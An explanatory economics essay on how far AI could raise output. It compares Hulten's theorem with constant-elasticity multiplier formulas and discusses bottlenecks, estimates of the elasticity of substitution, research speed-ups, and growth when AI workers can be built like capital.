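Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small changes, because it uses cost shares from before the change. The gain Anthropic calculates, 1.8 percentage points a year, adds up to 18 percent over ten years. In Anthropic's calculation, AI would produce the same total if it cut the cost of tasks that account for 11 percent of wages to one-fifth. Saving 80 percent on an 11 percent share gives only 9 percent, but Anthropic multiplies the share by the natural logarithm of 5, which is 1.61, and gets 18 percent. The two methods agree closely when savings are a few percent. At 80 percent they differ by a factor of two, and choosing between them requires an assumption about how easily people can substitute the cheaper tasks for others.

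New products have no earlier cost share. If an AI tutor at $5 a month attracts a million families who have never paid for tutoring, it saves them nothing, so the theorem gives a gain of zero. But the families spend $60 million a year on it and may value it at far more.

The method also leaves out the gains from reorganising work. Aghion and Bunel describe how early electric factories kept the layout of water-powered mills, with one long shaft driving all the machines. The productivity gains came around thirty years after the invention, when small motors let each machine run separately and factories could arrange them into assembly lines. Multiplying power's share of costs by the saving from electricity would have missed most of the benefit.

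Research is a more serious omission for long-run growth. If research accounts for 3 percent of a country's costs and AI halves the cost of research, Hulten's theorem gives a one-time gain of 1.5 percent. But if the country uses the saving to do twice as much research and discoveries arrive twice as fast, the extra growth could leave output over 20 percent higher after a decade than it would otherwise have been. The theorem does not capture this because firms pay for research according to what they expect to earn from it, while much of the benefit goes to others who copy or build on the results. Aghion and Bunel leave research out and say their estimate may therefore be a lower bound.

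Most of these estimates also hold AI's abilities at roughly their level when the researchers collected their data. Acemoglu's estimate of the savings is based on tools that firms used before 2024, and Anthropic's on conversations in 2025. Anthropic says that its result is not a prediction and thinks abilities are unlikely to stay the same for ten years. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on some research tasks within seven months in 2026, which supports that view.

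Economists can update the inputs every year, but a ten-year estimate also requires a forecast of what AI will be able to do. *The Impact of AI on US Productivity* (Bloom, 2026) contrasts Acemoglu's total of about 0.5 percent over a decade with Amodei's projection of 10 to 20 percent growth every year. Bloom suggests that managers' expectations may be the best data available because there are no clear historical precedents. Managers know how their firms plan to use AI, but most have no special knowledge of what it will be able to do in ten years.

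## Allowing for the tasks that remain slow

Hulten's theorem fails for large gains because it holds cost shares fixed. When AI makes some tasks very cheap, firms use more of them but usually spend less on them in total, so the tasks that are still expensive take up a larger share of costs. A cost function with a constant elasticity of substitution lets these shares change. Jones and Tonetti, Benjamin Jones, and Erdil and Besiroglu all use the same basic model, yet their best-known examples range from an 18 percent rise in output to a hundredfold increase.

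### The formula for the output multiplier

The formula starts from *C*, the lowest cost of producing one unit of output. Suppose that *C* and the price of every task are all 1 before AI arrives. AI then takes over tasks with a cost share of *s*. The cost of a unit of output is

*C* = [(1 − *s*)·*h*^(1−σ) + *s*·*a*^(1−σ)]^(1/(1−σ))

where *h* is the price of the tasks that people keep and *a* is the price of the tasks that AI takes over. AI lowers *a* from 1 to 1/λ. If wages and other input prices stay the same, *h* remains 1. The same budget then buys 1/*C* times as much output as before, so the output multiplier is

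*G* = [1 − *s* + *s*·λ^(−(1−σ))]^(−1/(1−σ))

When σ is 0.5, this simplifies to *G* = 1/(1 − *s* + *s*/√λ)². For example, if AI does a third of all work by cost and is 100 times cheaper than people, the part in brackets is 2/3 + 1/30, or 0.7, and *G* is 1/0.49, or about 2.0. The table gives *G* for other values of *s* and λ, with σ still at 0.5.

| Cost share of automated tasks (*s*) | λ = 2 | λ = 10 | λ = 100 | λ infinite |
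|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| One third | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| One half | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 6.8 | 28 | 100 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.6 | 84 | 10,000 |
| 100% | 2 | 10 | 100 | no limit |

Making AI more productive at automated tasks adds little to output while people still do most tasks, but adds a lot once AI does nearly all of them. With a third of tasks automated, raising λ from 10 to 100 increases output by only about a fifth. With 90 percent automated, the same improvement quadruples output. If AI does everything, *G* equals λ for any value of σ.

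The difference also affects the arrival-time test. When *s* is one third, the gain must arrive within 2 years to be explosive if λ is 10, and within 2.7 years if λ is 100. When *s* is 90 percent, the limits are about 7 years and nearly 13 years, respectively.

This happens because a further small saving raises output in proportion to the share of spending it applies to. When tasks that made up a third of costs become 100 times cheaper, their share falls to about 5 percent, so making them another 1 percent cheaper raises output by only 0.05 percent. If the tasks had made up 90 percent of costs, their share would still be 47 percent after the same fall in price, and another 1 percent saving would raise output by 0.47 percent.

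Simpler calculations assume particular values of σ in the formula. Adding up savings at the old cost shares is correct if σ is 0, meaning firms keep buying the same mix of tasks. Anthropic's method of multiplying the cost share by the logarithm of λ is correct if σ is 1. If tasks with an 11 percent cost share become five times cheaper, output rises by 10 percent when σ is 0, by 13 percent when it is 0.5, and by 19 percent when it is 1.

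The choice matters more for larger gains. If AI did all the labour in Aghion and Bunel's exposed tasks at a hundredth of the human cost, adding up the savings would give a multiplier of about 1.5, a gain that would average 30 percent a year if it arrived over 19 months. With σ at 0.5, the multiplier is 2.1, and the gain could take almost three years to arrive and still average 30 percent a year.

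Developers can use computing power to increase either *s* or λ. In *GATE* (2025), a model that links investment in computing to automation, training larger AI models mainly increases the number of tasks that AI can do, while computing power for running them determines how much work AI does on those tasks. Running a model for longer can make up for some missing training, unless the task is too complex for the model. Making up for a tenfold shortfall in training takes roughly 10 to 100 times as much computing per task. Adding chips to run today's models would therefore eventually stop raising output much unless developers also trained models that could do more kinds of work.

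### Whether freed workers and machines can move

The multiplier depends on what happens to the people and machines that used to do the automated tasks. In the formula above, they move to the remaining tasks and are as productive there as anyone else. Benjamin Jones assumes that a research laboratory can spend its savings on whatever it needs most, and Erdil and Besiroglu assume that the economy can divide a fixed stock of inputs among tasks in any way. If AI is infinitely productive, both assumptions give

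*G* = (1 − *s*)^(−1/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti begin with a simpler exercise in which the remaining tasks get no extra inputs. Their result is

*G* = (1 − *s*)^(−σ/(1−σ))

Dividing one formula by the other gives 1/(1 − *s*). If AI lets 90 percent of the work be done without any of the existing inputs, the remaining 10 percent can receive ten times as many, and output is ten times as high as it would be if those inputs stayed where they were. The publisher's ceiling doubled from 2 to 4 for the same reason when translators retrained as checkers.

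The table applies both assumptions to the examples in these papers, with AI infinitely productive at the automated tasks.

| Automated tasks | σ | *G* if inputs stay put | *G* if inputs move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of output | 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| Cognitive work, one third of output | 0.3 | 1.19 | 1.78 |
| Cognitive work, one third of output | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Cognitive work, half of all inputs | 0.2 | 1.19 | 2.4 |
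| 90% of tasks | 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 90% of tasks | 0.5 | 10 | 100 |

Software makes little difference in either column. Jones and Tonetti calculate that even with σ as high as 0.75, infinitely productive software would raise output by only 6 percent if no inputs moved.

In their example of cognitive work, labour receives about two thirds of output, and half of that pays for work that someone could do remotely on a computer. They estimate that automating this work would raise output by 18 percent when σ is 0.3, although their formula gives nearly 19. If all inputs could move freely to other tasks, the gain would be 78 percent. Conversable Economist quotes a 19 percent gain from an essay by Charles Jones, in which AI replaces half of all inputs. Free movement would raise that gain to 138 percent, assuming σ is 0.2, the value that reproduces his figure. These low estimates therefore depend on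 displaced workers producing nothing elsewhere, as well as on strong bottlenecks.

Neither assumption is realistic for long. If nobody moved, all income would go to the remaining work. In the cognitive example, pay for that work would rise by 78 percent, so accountants would have a strong reason to retrain as electricians. But office computers can't be turned into vans or drills, so the new electricians might lack equipment. If the displaced workers move but the amount of equipment stays the same, the gain in this example is 48 percent, about halfway between the two results in the table.

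Workers also need time to move into physical jobs. For growth to average 30 percent a year, a multiplier of 1.78 has to arrive within 2.2 years. By then, AI would have to take over all cognitive work, and a large part of the workforce would have to become fully productive in physical jobs. Without that move, the gain is too small for explosive growth, however quickly it arrives. Automating cognitive work at a σ of 0.3 is therefore very unlikely to cause explosive growth by itself, though it could if investors responded by building far more machines.

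Jones and Tonetti's full model does let workers move, so when people do fewer tasks, each remaining task gets more labour. If the automated tasks are almost free, halving the share of tasks that people do multiplies output by about 2.7 when σ is 0.3 and by 4 when σ is 0.5. Benjamin Jones's formula gives the same results, so the papers differ much less on how automation works than their examples suggest. They differ mainly in the value of σ, the share of tasks they automate and whether they allow time for workers to move.

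### When few tasks remain

The hundredfold gain in the table comes from Erdil and Besiroglu, who warn that treating AI as infinitely productive can exaggerate results when few tasks remain unautomated. With 90 percent of tasks automated, the multiplier is 28 if λ is 100, compared with 100 if AI is infinitely productive. With 99 percent automated, it is 84 compared with 10,000.

The infinite case is a good approximation only while AI does a small part of the work. When σ is 0.5 and *s* is one third, a λ of about 85 is enough to reach nine tenths of the ceiling. The λ required rises to about 28,000 when *s* is 90 percent, and to more than 3 million when *s* is 99 percent. At those higher shares, the estimates depend almost entirely on how productive AI becomes.

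Large multipliers also require a huge amount of AI work. When *s* is 90 percent and λ is 100, the formula implies that AI would have to produce about 53 times as much output in the automated tasks as people and machines did before. Erdil and Besiroglu's 2023 estimate of how many simulated workers the world's computers could run implies that companies would first have to build far more chips. The formula takes the price of AI work as given and does not account for how quickly the supply of that work can grow.

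The assumption that only 10 percent of tasks would remain also has no firm basis. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, a task remains if AI costs about as much as a person or more, and they see no obvious reason why such tasks should be less than a quarter of the total. With a quarter left, the ceiling falls from 100 to 16, and output rises only 9.5-fold if λ is 100. That increase could still be explosive if it happened within about eight and a half years, but it is less than a tenth of the original figure.

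Some economists expect a few tasks to stay with people for decades. Jones and Tonetti's examples include teaching a kindergarten class, rewiring an old building and caring for a dementia patient at night. If 5 percent of tasks could never be automated, infinitely productive machines doing the rest would raise output 20-fold at a σ of 0.5, or 3.6-fold at 0.3, even if no inputs moved between tasks. Growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people improve at those remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year.

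Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) rejects this scenario. The post predicts that by about 2030 AI and robots will be more productive than people at whichever of these tasks growth requires. It also argues that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link.

This is correct if machines can do every task and investors can build more of everything that production needs. But the post also predicts that other limits, such as energy, will remain after 2030. The formula applies to scarce energy just as it does to scarce workers. If energy accounted for 10 percent of costs and its supply couldn't grow, σ would still determine how much the economy gained from free labour. At a σ of 0.5, output could rise at most tenfold, because workers and machines can't be turned into energy.

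The more important disagreement is about when robots will match a typical worker at general labour. The post predicts this will happen around the end of the decade, while by its reading Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario implies the 2040s or later. If AI can do any office job but no physical work, *s* stays far from 1, and even extreme ability at office work adds little.

### What would make research ten times as fast

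The same formula explains Benjamin Jones's condition for making research ten times as fast on the same budget. In his example, σ is 0.5, and machines of all kinds, from microscopes to computers, do half of the tasks for a third of the spending, which implies that they do their tasks for a quarter of what people would charge.

If machines became infinitely productive, only the tasks left to people would cost anything. The multiplier would be 1 divided by the square of those tasks' original share of spending. For research to go ten times as fast, that share would have to be 1/√10, or about 32 percent. People's tasks start at 67 percent of spending, so even infinitely productive AI would have to take over slightly more than half of them.

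The table shows how many times faster research would go, according to Jones's formula. The columns give the improvement in machines' productivity at all the tasks they do.

| Human research tasks that AI takes over | No improvement | 10 times | 100 times | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 80% | 1.9 | 9.6 | 27 | 56 |
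| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| All | 2.25 | 22.5 | 225 | no limit |

Research would speed up by a factor of 2.25 if machines became infinitely productive but took over no new tasks, or if they took over every task but were no more productive than today's. A tenfold speed-up requires both more automation and more productive machines. The more tasks AI takes over, the less productive it has to be. If it took over all of them, machines would need to become only 4.4 times as productive.

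The requirement that AI take over about half of human research tasks depends heavily on σ. If σ were two thirds, which would make bottlenecks weaker, the requirement would fall to 30 percent. If σ were 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use for the economy, it would rise to 70 percent.

The table is too optimistic in one respect. It applies the improvements to a laboratory's buildings and to every machine it uses, including telescopes and centrifuges, but better AI doesn't directly improve most of these. If AI did only half of the tasks that machines do now, making it infinitely productive would speed up research by a factor of 1.44 instead of 2.25.

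The gains may also shrink with time. The table shows the initial speedup in research, but Jones expects the long-run effect on economic growth to be smaller because each discovery tends to make the next one harder.

The share of tasks that AI can take over varies widely between fields. In pure mathematics and software design, almost all of the work is thinking, so Jones expects that very capable AI could speed up progress enormously. In drug development and particle physics, where experiments are a large part of the work, the same AI might achieve much less. If σ is 0.5 and more than half of the work people do in such a field can't be done on a computer, even Amodei's millions of AI geniuses would not make its research ten times as fast.

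New tools can also create new work for people. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall, who discusses how computers vastly improved important tasks in particle physics while people kept doing much of the research. A forecast based only on researchers' current tasks could therefore overestimate how much of their future work AI will take over. On the other hand, a laboratory might redesign its research around what AI does well and drop some of the slow tasks, which such a forecast would also miss.

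### The double bottleneck

Benjamin Jones describes a "double bottleneck". Slow tasks limit progress within each area of research, and industries with slow progress limit the gain to the whole economy, because people still need what those industries produce. Speeding up research tenfold in some industries would therefore not make the whole economy grow ten times as fast.

The limit across industries is a version of the economist William Baumol's "cost disease", in which activities that improve slowly become relatively more expensive and take up a growing share of spending. Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this idea to AI in 2017, arguing that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

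Suppose productivity grows by 2 percent a year in every industry until AI makes research ten times as fast in some of them, raising their productivity growth to 20 percent. Productivity in the other industries keeps growing at 2 percent. If σ between industries is 0.5 and workers can move freely, the economy grows as follows.

| Industries with faster research, by initial share of spending | First year | Average, years 1–10 | Average, years 11–20 | Average, years 21–30 |
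|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | about 11% | 8.9% | 5.9% | 4.0% |
| 90% | about 18% | 17.2% | 14.7% | 11.4% |
| All | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

When half of industries speed up, overall growth falls steadily even though progress in those industries never slows. Their products become so cheap that their share of spending drops from 50 percent to 31 percent after ten years and 8 percent after thirty. By then, most spending goes to industries that are improving by only 2 percent a year. If 90 percent of industries speed up, fast growth lasts much longer but still declines.

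The 20 percent in this example applies only if AI has already overcome the bottlenecks within research. In drug development, for instance, AI would have to take over more than half of the human tasks, including much of the work on experiments and trials. To speed up the whole economy, it would have to do the equivalent in most other important industries.

The example probably exaggerates the second bottleneck because it assumes that discoveries help only the industry that made them. Faster progress in materials science could make buildings cheaper, and better robots could speed up farming and care work. The more widely discoveries spread, the fewer industries would stay at 2 percent. But spreading them often requires slow work, such as testing a new material for years before builders can rely on it.

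## Choosing a value for the strength of bottlenecks

Forecasters who agree about what AI can do may still expect very different gains because they use different values of σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Suppose AI takes over 90 percent of tasks, measured by cost, and the displaced workers and machines can move freely to the remaining 10 percent. The table applies the output multiplier formula to this case.

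| σ | *G* if λ = 10 | *G* if λ = 100 | *G* if λ is infinite | Longest arrival time for 30% a year if λ is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.2 | 17 | 27 | 12.5 years |
| 0.5 | 6.8 | 28 | 100 | 17.5 years |
| 0.7 | 7.3 | 42 | about 2,150 | 29 years |

If AI is infinitely productive, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.7 makes the multiplier 80 times as large. If AI does the work at a tenth of the human cost, the same change raises the multiplier by less than a fifth. A rough value of σ is therefore enough for a forecaster who expects a λ of about 10, but not for one who expects AI work to be almost free.

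Jones and Tonetti, the best-known users of the model, have lowered their value of σ more than once. They used 0.5 in the January 2026 version of their paper, partly because other researchers often do, and 0.3 in the March version. In July, Bayesian Investor discussed a version that used 0.2. With infinitely productive AI, these revisions lower the multiplier in the example above from 100 to 27 and then to 18.

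### Estimates from capital and labour

Economists have rarely measured substitution between tasks, but they have many estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour. This elasticity describes how firms respond when wages change relative to the cost of machines. If wages rise by 10 percent and firms then use 5 percent more machinery per worker, the elasticity is about 0.5. The table shows two surveys of such estimates and two recent studies.

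| Study | Evidence | Elasticity between capital and labour |
|---|---|---|
| Gechert and colleagues | Survey of published estimates | 0.3 on average |
| Young | US industry accounts, covering capital, labour and purchased inputs | 0.4–0.5 |
| Knoblach and colleagues | Survey of estimates for the US economy | 0.45–0.87 |
| Oberfield and Raval | US manufacturing | 0.5–0.7 |

All four are below 1, but they leave a lot of room for choice. Jones and Tonetti cited the survey by Gechert and colleagues in January as an example of surveys with medians around 0.5, and in March for a mean of 0.3.

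An elasticity between capital and labour also differs from σ, the elasticity between tasks. Suppose wages at a warehouse rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of machines. If people and machines keep their existing tasks, a σ of 0.3 means the firm uses 3 percent more machinery per worker. But the higher wages also lead the firm to use robots instead of people to load pallets, which adds another 3 percent. An economist who sees only the totals will estimate an elasticity of 0.6.

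In Jones and Tonetti's model, this switching always pushes the measured elasticity above σ. They therefore treat the published estimates as an upper limit on σ and use this to justify a value of 0.3.

The measured elasticity also rises with the time firms have to adjust. In the month after a pay rise, the warehouse's owner can do little except cut overtime. Within a year the owner can buy robots, and within ten years build a new warehouse around them. Studies of short-term changes will therefore tend to find lower values than studies of changes over decades.

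Using a long-run elasticity between capital and labour as σ can count automation twice. A forecast that specifies which tasks AI takes over already includes the switch from people to machines. Using the warehouse's 0.6 instead of 0.3 then raises the multiplier in the 90 percent example from 27 to 316.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) questions an assumption behind the upper limit on σ. In Jones and Tonetti's model, either a person or a machine can do each task alone, but in practice they often do it together. A haulage firm needs one driver for every lorry, so it can't save on drivers by buying more lorries. If its customers can easily replace deliveries with other services, the elasticity between capital and labour may be lower than the elasticity between tasks. The published estimates would then no longer set an upper limit on σ.

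### A check from the history of automation

Jones and Tonetti's historical data offer another way to test values of σ. They estimate that firms in the US private business sector automated about 1.7 percent of people's remaining tasks each year. In the model, concentrating people on fewer tasks raises the productivity of labour by

*x* / (1 − σ)

percent a year, where *x* is the percentage of people's tasks that firms automate each year. The contribution is 2.4 percent if σ is 0.3 and 3.4 percent if σ is 0.5.

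Labour's productivity, as the model defines it, grew by about 2.3 percent a year. If σ were 0.5, people's skill at their tasks and all other sources of growth would together have had to decline by at least 0.9 percent a year. That seems unlikely over seven decades in which medicine, management and education improved. If we rule out any such decline, σ can be at most about 0.25.

This would be a strong argument for low values if the automation rate were reliable, but the rate comes from ChatGPT's classification of tasks. If the true rate were half as high, the limit on σ would rise to about 0.65. A careful historical count of automated tasks would therefore narrow the range more than another survey of capital and labour would.

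### Estimates from research teams

Benjamin Jones reports a more direct estimate of σ for research, which he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor published in 2019. They studied papers and patents in hundreds of fields, comparing the impact of each team's work with the records of its individual members. σ was below 1 in every field and about 0.5 in the median field.

At that value, a team's result is close to the harmonic average of its members' records, which gives more weight to the weaker members. If one inventor's work usually has an impact of 1 and another's has an impact of 9, the harmonic average is 1.8, while the ordinary average is 5.

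This study is the best available evidence for research because it relates inputs to results. But its inputs are colleagues, not tasks. A strong scientist can redo a weak colleague's analysis, whereas no amount of analysis can replace a clinical trial that hasn't been run. Researchers also choose their collaborators, so the teams differ in ways the study may not capture.

The evidence supports a σ below 1 much better than it supports any particular value. For a forecast that specifies which tasks AI takes over, 0.3 to 0.5 is a reasonable range for the first several years. For longer periods, forecasters should also try 0.7, because firms will have had time to change how their tasks depend on each other.

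### The argument from computers

Economists who favour low values also point to machines that already far outperform people. Benjamin Jones gives the example of inverting a large matrix, a standard step in statistical work, which he says would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute. If a lifetime means 40 years of full-time work, the computer is nearly 5 million times as fast, yet economics has not advanced anywhere near that quickly.

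Charles Jones makes the same point about the whole economy. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but U.S. growth has stayed near 2 percent a year. People still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

These facts are good evidence against a high σ, but they barely help us choose between low values. Suppose the tasks that computers do accounted for 3 percent of all costs in the 1970s and then became 100 million times cheaper. The total gain in output would be 4 percent if σ is 0.3, 6 percent if it is 0.5, 29 percent if it is 0.9 and 74 percent if it is 1. Over 50 years, the difference between 0.3 and 0.5 is less than 0.04 percentage points of growth a year, too small to detect in the data.

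Steady growth also doesn't prove that computers contributed little. In his talk *AI and Economic Growth*, Charles Jones (2025) suggests that new ideas are getting harder to find, and that growth might have slowed without inventions such as computers.

Spending on computers is a separate test. According to Jones and Tonetti, the share of US private business income paid to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Jones's talk gives lower figures with the same pattern. Jones and Tonetti say the fall is exactly what we should expect for something that keeps getting cheaper if σ is below 1.

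The size of the fall is harder to reconcile with a σ of 0.3. If computing became 100 times cheaper after 2000 and computers kept doing the same tasks, their share should have dropped from 4.3 to about 0.2 percent. Under the same assumptions, a fall to 3.0 percent would imply a σ of about 0.92. Computers probably took on many new tasks, from navigation to selling advertisements, which kept spending up. The data are therefore consistent with strong bottlenecks and many new uses, or with weak bottlenecks and few new uses. The share rose in the 1990s even though computers were also getting cheaper then, which shows how much new uses can matter.

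### AlphaFold and drug development

AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is a more recent example. Finding these shapes had taken laboratories great effort, and AlphaFold's creators won a Nobel Prize. But Benjamin Jones argues that even a radical improvement in this task does little by itself to speed up drug design.

To develop a cancer drug, for instance, researchers must first find a mutation that drives the cancer and work out what the affected protein does. Knowing the protein's shape helps, but chemical changes inside the cell also affect how it behaves. Researchers then need a compound that blocks the protein strongly with few side effects, and they must test it in cells, animals and people.

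The example shows that the strength of bottlenecks depends on the goal. AlphaFold has removed nearly all the work of finding a protein's shape, but that is only one of many steps toward an approved drug. It is too early to measure AlphaFold's full effect on medicine, because a drug project that began in 2021, when DeepMind published the prize-winning version, could easily still be in trials.

Charles Jones gives a similar example from hospitals. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said we should stop training radiologists, yet there are now more of them and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their job. The example supports a σ below 1 for medical work, although demand for scans may have grown for other reasons.

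### Will AI take over the bottlenecks?

The main reply to the argument from computers is that earlier machines did narrow tasks, whereas AI can learn many different ones. Bayesian Investor dates this change to about ten years ago, when researchers began moving from systems built for one task to systems that can apply what they learn to others. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, so they would barely reflect this change. Bayesian Investor also cites METR's finding that AI can complete longer and longer tasks, and expects the same pattern in physical work.

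This reply is persuasive about cognitive work. Charles Jones gives choosing what to investigate as an example of a task left to people, but Anthropic's agents, guided by experts, have already narrowed thousands of candidate enzyme systems to 20 worth reporting. The reply's extension to physical work has much weaker support, because METR's tests involve work on a computer and provide little evidence about robots.

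In the March version of Jones and Tonetti's paper, σ is 0.3 in every scenario, but growth speeds up far more when machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Bayesian Investor therefore goes too far in attributing the slow growth in their model almost entirely to its low σ.

Coey focuses on parts of the model other than σ. Jones and Tonetti assume that new ideas improve machines at all tasks through a single stock of knowledge, but Coey expects companies to direct their research at bottlenecks, where improvements are worth most. He also suggests that AI could help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would make research more productive than in the past.

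*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) provides some theoretical support for the first of these points. In its model, machines improve at a task as they collect data on it. When σ is below 1, investment flows disproportionately to tasks with little data, and automation keeps spreading. Strong bottlenecks therefore encourage investment in removing them. But that investment may not succeed, and some tasks may lack data because every case is different or because mistakes are dangerous.

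Coey's point about people and machines working together could matter even if AI never takes over the last tasks. Suppose people do 10 percent of tasks and AI does the rest for almost nothing. If AI tools make people twice as productive at their remaining tasks, total output doubles, whatever the value of σ. An electrician whose AI system finds every fault in advance might rewire two houses in the time one takes today.

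These objections imply that AI will take over more tasks, or improve the remaining ones faster, than Jones and Tonetti assume, but none of them shows that σ is high. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which bottlenecks remain, but growth can still accelerate without limit if automation advances fast enough.

Coey wrote about the January version of the paper. The March version adds a scenario in which all machines improve like computers, which partly addresses his complaint that the paper only extrapolates from the past. It still uses a single stock of knowledge and assumes that either a person or a machine does each task alone. Jones and Tonetti agree with their critics that growth can explode once machines have taken over the last weak links. Charles Jones says that he is biased towards pessimism, but that he finds the case for AI being different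 from earlier technologies persuasive over the next 25 years.

### Can firms redesign work around the bottlenecks?

Firms may also rearrange their work so that slow tasks matter less. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps that firms can group in different ways. When AI does several steps in a row, they form a chain that needs no human work between steps.

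For example, suppose a report has five steps that each take a person an hour. AI can do all of them instantly except the third, and a person needs half an hour to check the results of each unbroken run of AI steps. The person checks the first two steps, does the third, and checks the last two, which takes two hours in total. If AI learns to do the third step as well, the person only has to do one half-hour check, which makes them four times as productive.

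A firm might even give AI a step that people do better, because the gain from a longer chain of automated steps outweighs the loss in quality. Improvements in AI can therefore have little effect for a while and then a sudden large one. An economist who measured σ before the last step was automated would conclude that the bottleneck was severe and miss how quickly it could disappear.

Jones and Tonetti handle redesign differently, assuming that the basic tasks stay the same while people invent new procedures for them. Farmers have always had to till the soil, for instance, but they went from hand tools to ox-drawn ploughs and then to satellite-guided tractors. In this view, a better procedure raises productivity at a task and leaves σ unchanged. The approach works well for tilling but less well for the report, where most of the gain comes from no longer passing work back and forth.

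Substitution could also become harder as AI spreads. *AI and Scale* (2026) models the adoption of computer vision and uses an experiment to estimate the cost of training AI for each task. It projects that 23 percent of US firms, employing 60 percent of workers, will use the technology by 2035. As adoption rises in the model, the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI falls from above 1 to below 1, so labour's share of income first shrinks and then recovers. Early evidence of AI easily replacing workers could therefore make the remaining bottlenecks look weaker than they are. A forecast covering several decades should let σ change, or at least show results for more than one value.

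### An experiment to measure σ

Benjamin Jones proposes measuring the strength of bottlenecks by varying the inputs to each task and recording how the final result changes. Researchers would choose a goal, such as reproducing a published study, and list the tasks it requires. They would then randomly assign teams more or less help with particular tasks, and find the value of σ that best fits the results.

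The changes in inputs would have to be large. Suppose a project has two equally important tasks, analysis and laboratory work, and a team does more analysis but the same amount of laboratory work. The table shows the team's output compared with normal.

| σ | Twice as much analysis | 10 times as much | 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.25 | 1.34 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 |
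| 0.7 | 1.38 | 2.41 | 3.72 |

The results for 0.5 and 0.7 differ by only about 3 percent when a team has twice as much analysis, too little to notice among the ordinary differences between teams, but by about a third when it has ten times as much. Earlier researchers could rarely afford a tenfold increase, but AI now makes it fairly cheap.

The experiment would also need to control whether teams can move people and money between tasks. Suppose half of a project's work becomes instant and output doubles. That implies a σ of 0.5 if the freed resources stay idle, but a σ of 0 if they have already moved to the other half. The two cases are easy to confuse when applying Amdahl's law. A computer that finishes one part of a program goes straight on to the next, so its time moves between parts and the matching σ in the multiplier formula is 0. Jones instead says that the law corresponds to a σ of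 0.5, because the speeds of the parts combine as a harmonic average.

A good experiment would therefore include some teams with a fixed budget for each task and others that can divide their budget between tasks as they like. Running the second group for several months would show whether σ rises as teams learn to reorganise their work. Researchers would also have to score the final result by its value to a user, since counting completed tasks would hide a bottleneck that made the whole project useless.

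AI agents could make a first version much cheaper, because researchers can give hundreds of copies different amounts of computing power for each task. This version would estimate σ only for work done entirely on a computer. For drug development or construction, researchers would also have to vary laboratory time, equipment or skilled labour, and wait months or years for results.

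## Adding AI workers that can be built like machines

In the formula for the output multiplier, automating every task raises output only λ-fold, because the formula holds the economy's total inputs fixed. But an economy that produces more can also build more chips and robots. If AI can do nearly all work, people can increase the supply of labour by investing output, as they already do with machines. This is the strongest argument for explosive growth, and it works even if AI is no better than an average worker at any task.

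Labour currently limits what investment can achieve. Suppose workers receive 70 percent of income and capital owners receive 30 percent. In the standard formula, doubling the stock of machines raises output by 23 percent if the number of workers stays the same. The next doubling costs twice as much and again adds only 23 percent. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) gives the example of handing out more and more laptops, which eventually achieves nothing because nobody is left to use them. If firms could buy workers as well as machines, doubling both would double output, and each round of investment would add as much per dollar as the last.

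*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) describes the extreme case, in which machines can replace people completely. Growth then depends on how quickly machines can produce more machines. If machines produce 1.5 times their own value in a year and investors put a fifth of that into new machines, output grows by 30 percent a year.

The machines can be expensive at first. Suppose a robot costs $200,000 a year and does a job that pays a person $50,000. If wages rise by 2 percent a year, the robot becomes cheaper than the person after about 70 years, even if robots never improve. Trammell and Korinek conclude that if people can build machines that do all work, whatever the price, rising wages will eventually make them profitable.

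### A growth formula without new technology

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how fast such an economy would grow if technology stood still. Their result is

*g* ≈ 1,262 × *S* × *c*^(−0.7)

where *g* is the yearly growth rate before depreciation, *S* is the saving rate (the fraction of output that people invest) and *c* is the human-equivalent cost, in dollars. This is what it costs to build and run an AI that does the work of one average worker. The exponent comes from labour's 70 percent share of income, and the 1,262 comes mostly from US data for 2019, when about 180 million workers and $70 trillion of capital produced $20 trillion of output.

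In the model, investors spend 70 percent of their money on AI workers and 30 percent on other capital, the split that gives the fastest growth. If an AI worker equivalent to one human costs $15,000, each dollar of this combined stock produces about $1.50 of output a year, compared with 29 cents per dollar of US capital in 2019. Reinvesting a fifth of the output makes the stock, and therefore output, grow by 30 percent a year.

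The table uses a saving rate of 20 percent. The last two columns subtract depreciation, assuming that other capital loses 5 percent of its value each year.

| Human-equivalent cost | Growth before depreciation | If AI workers lose 10% of their value a year | If they lose 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 6% | none | none |
| $15,000 | 30% | 22% | 8% |
| $1,500 | 150% | 142% | about 130% |

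If each AI worker cost $150,000, they would wear out faster than investors replaced them, so growth would still depend on people. At $15,000, the result depends heavily on how long the chips last. Erdil and Besiroglu treat depreciation as negligible in their main calculation, but note that if it were about 30 percent a year, the saving rate would have to double to 40 percent, a level some East Asian countries have reached.

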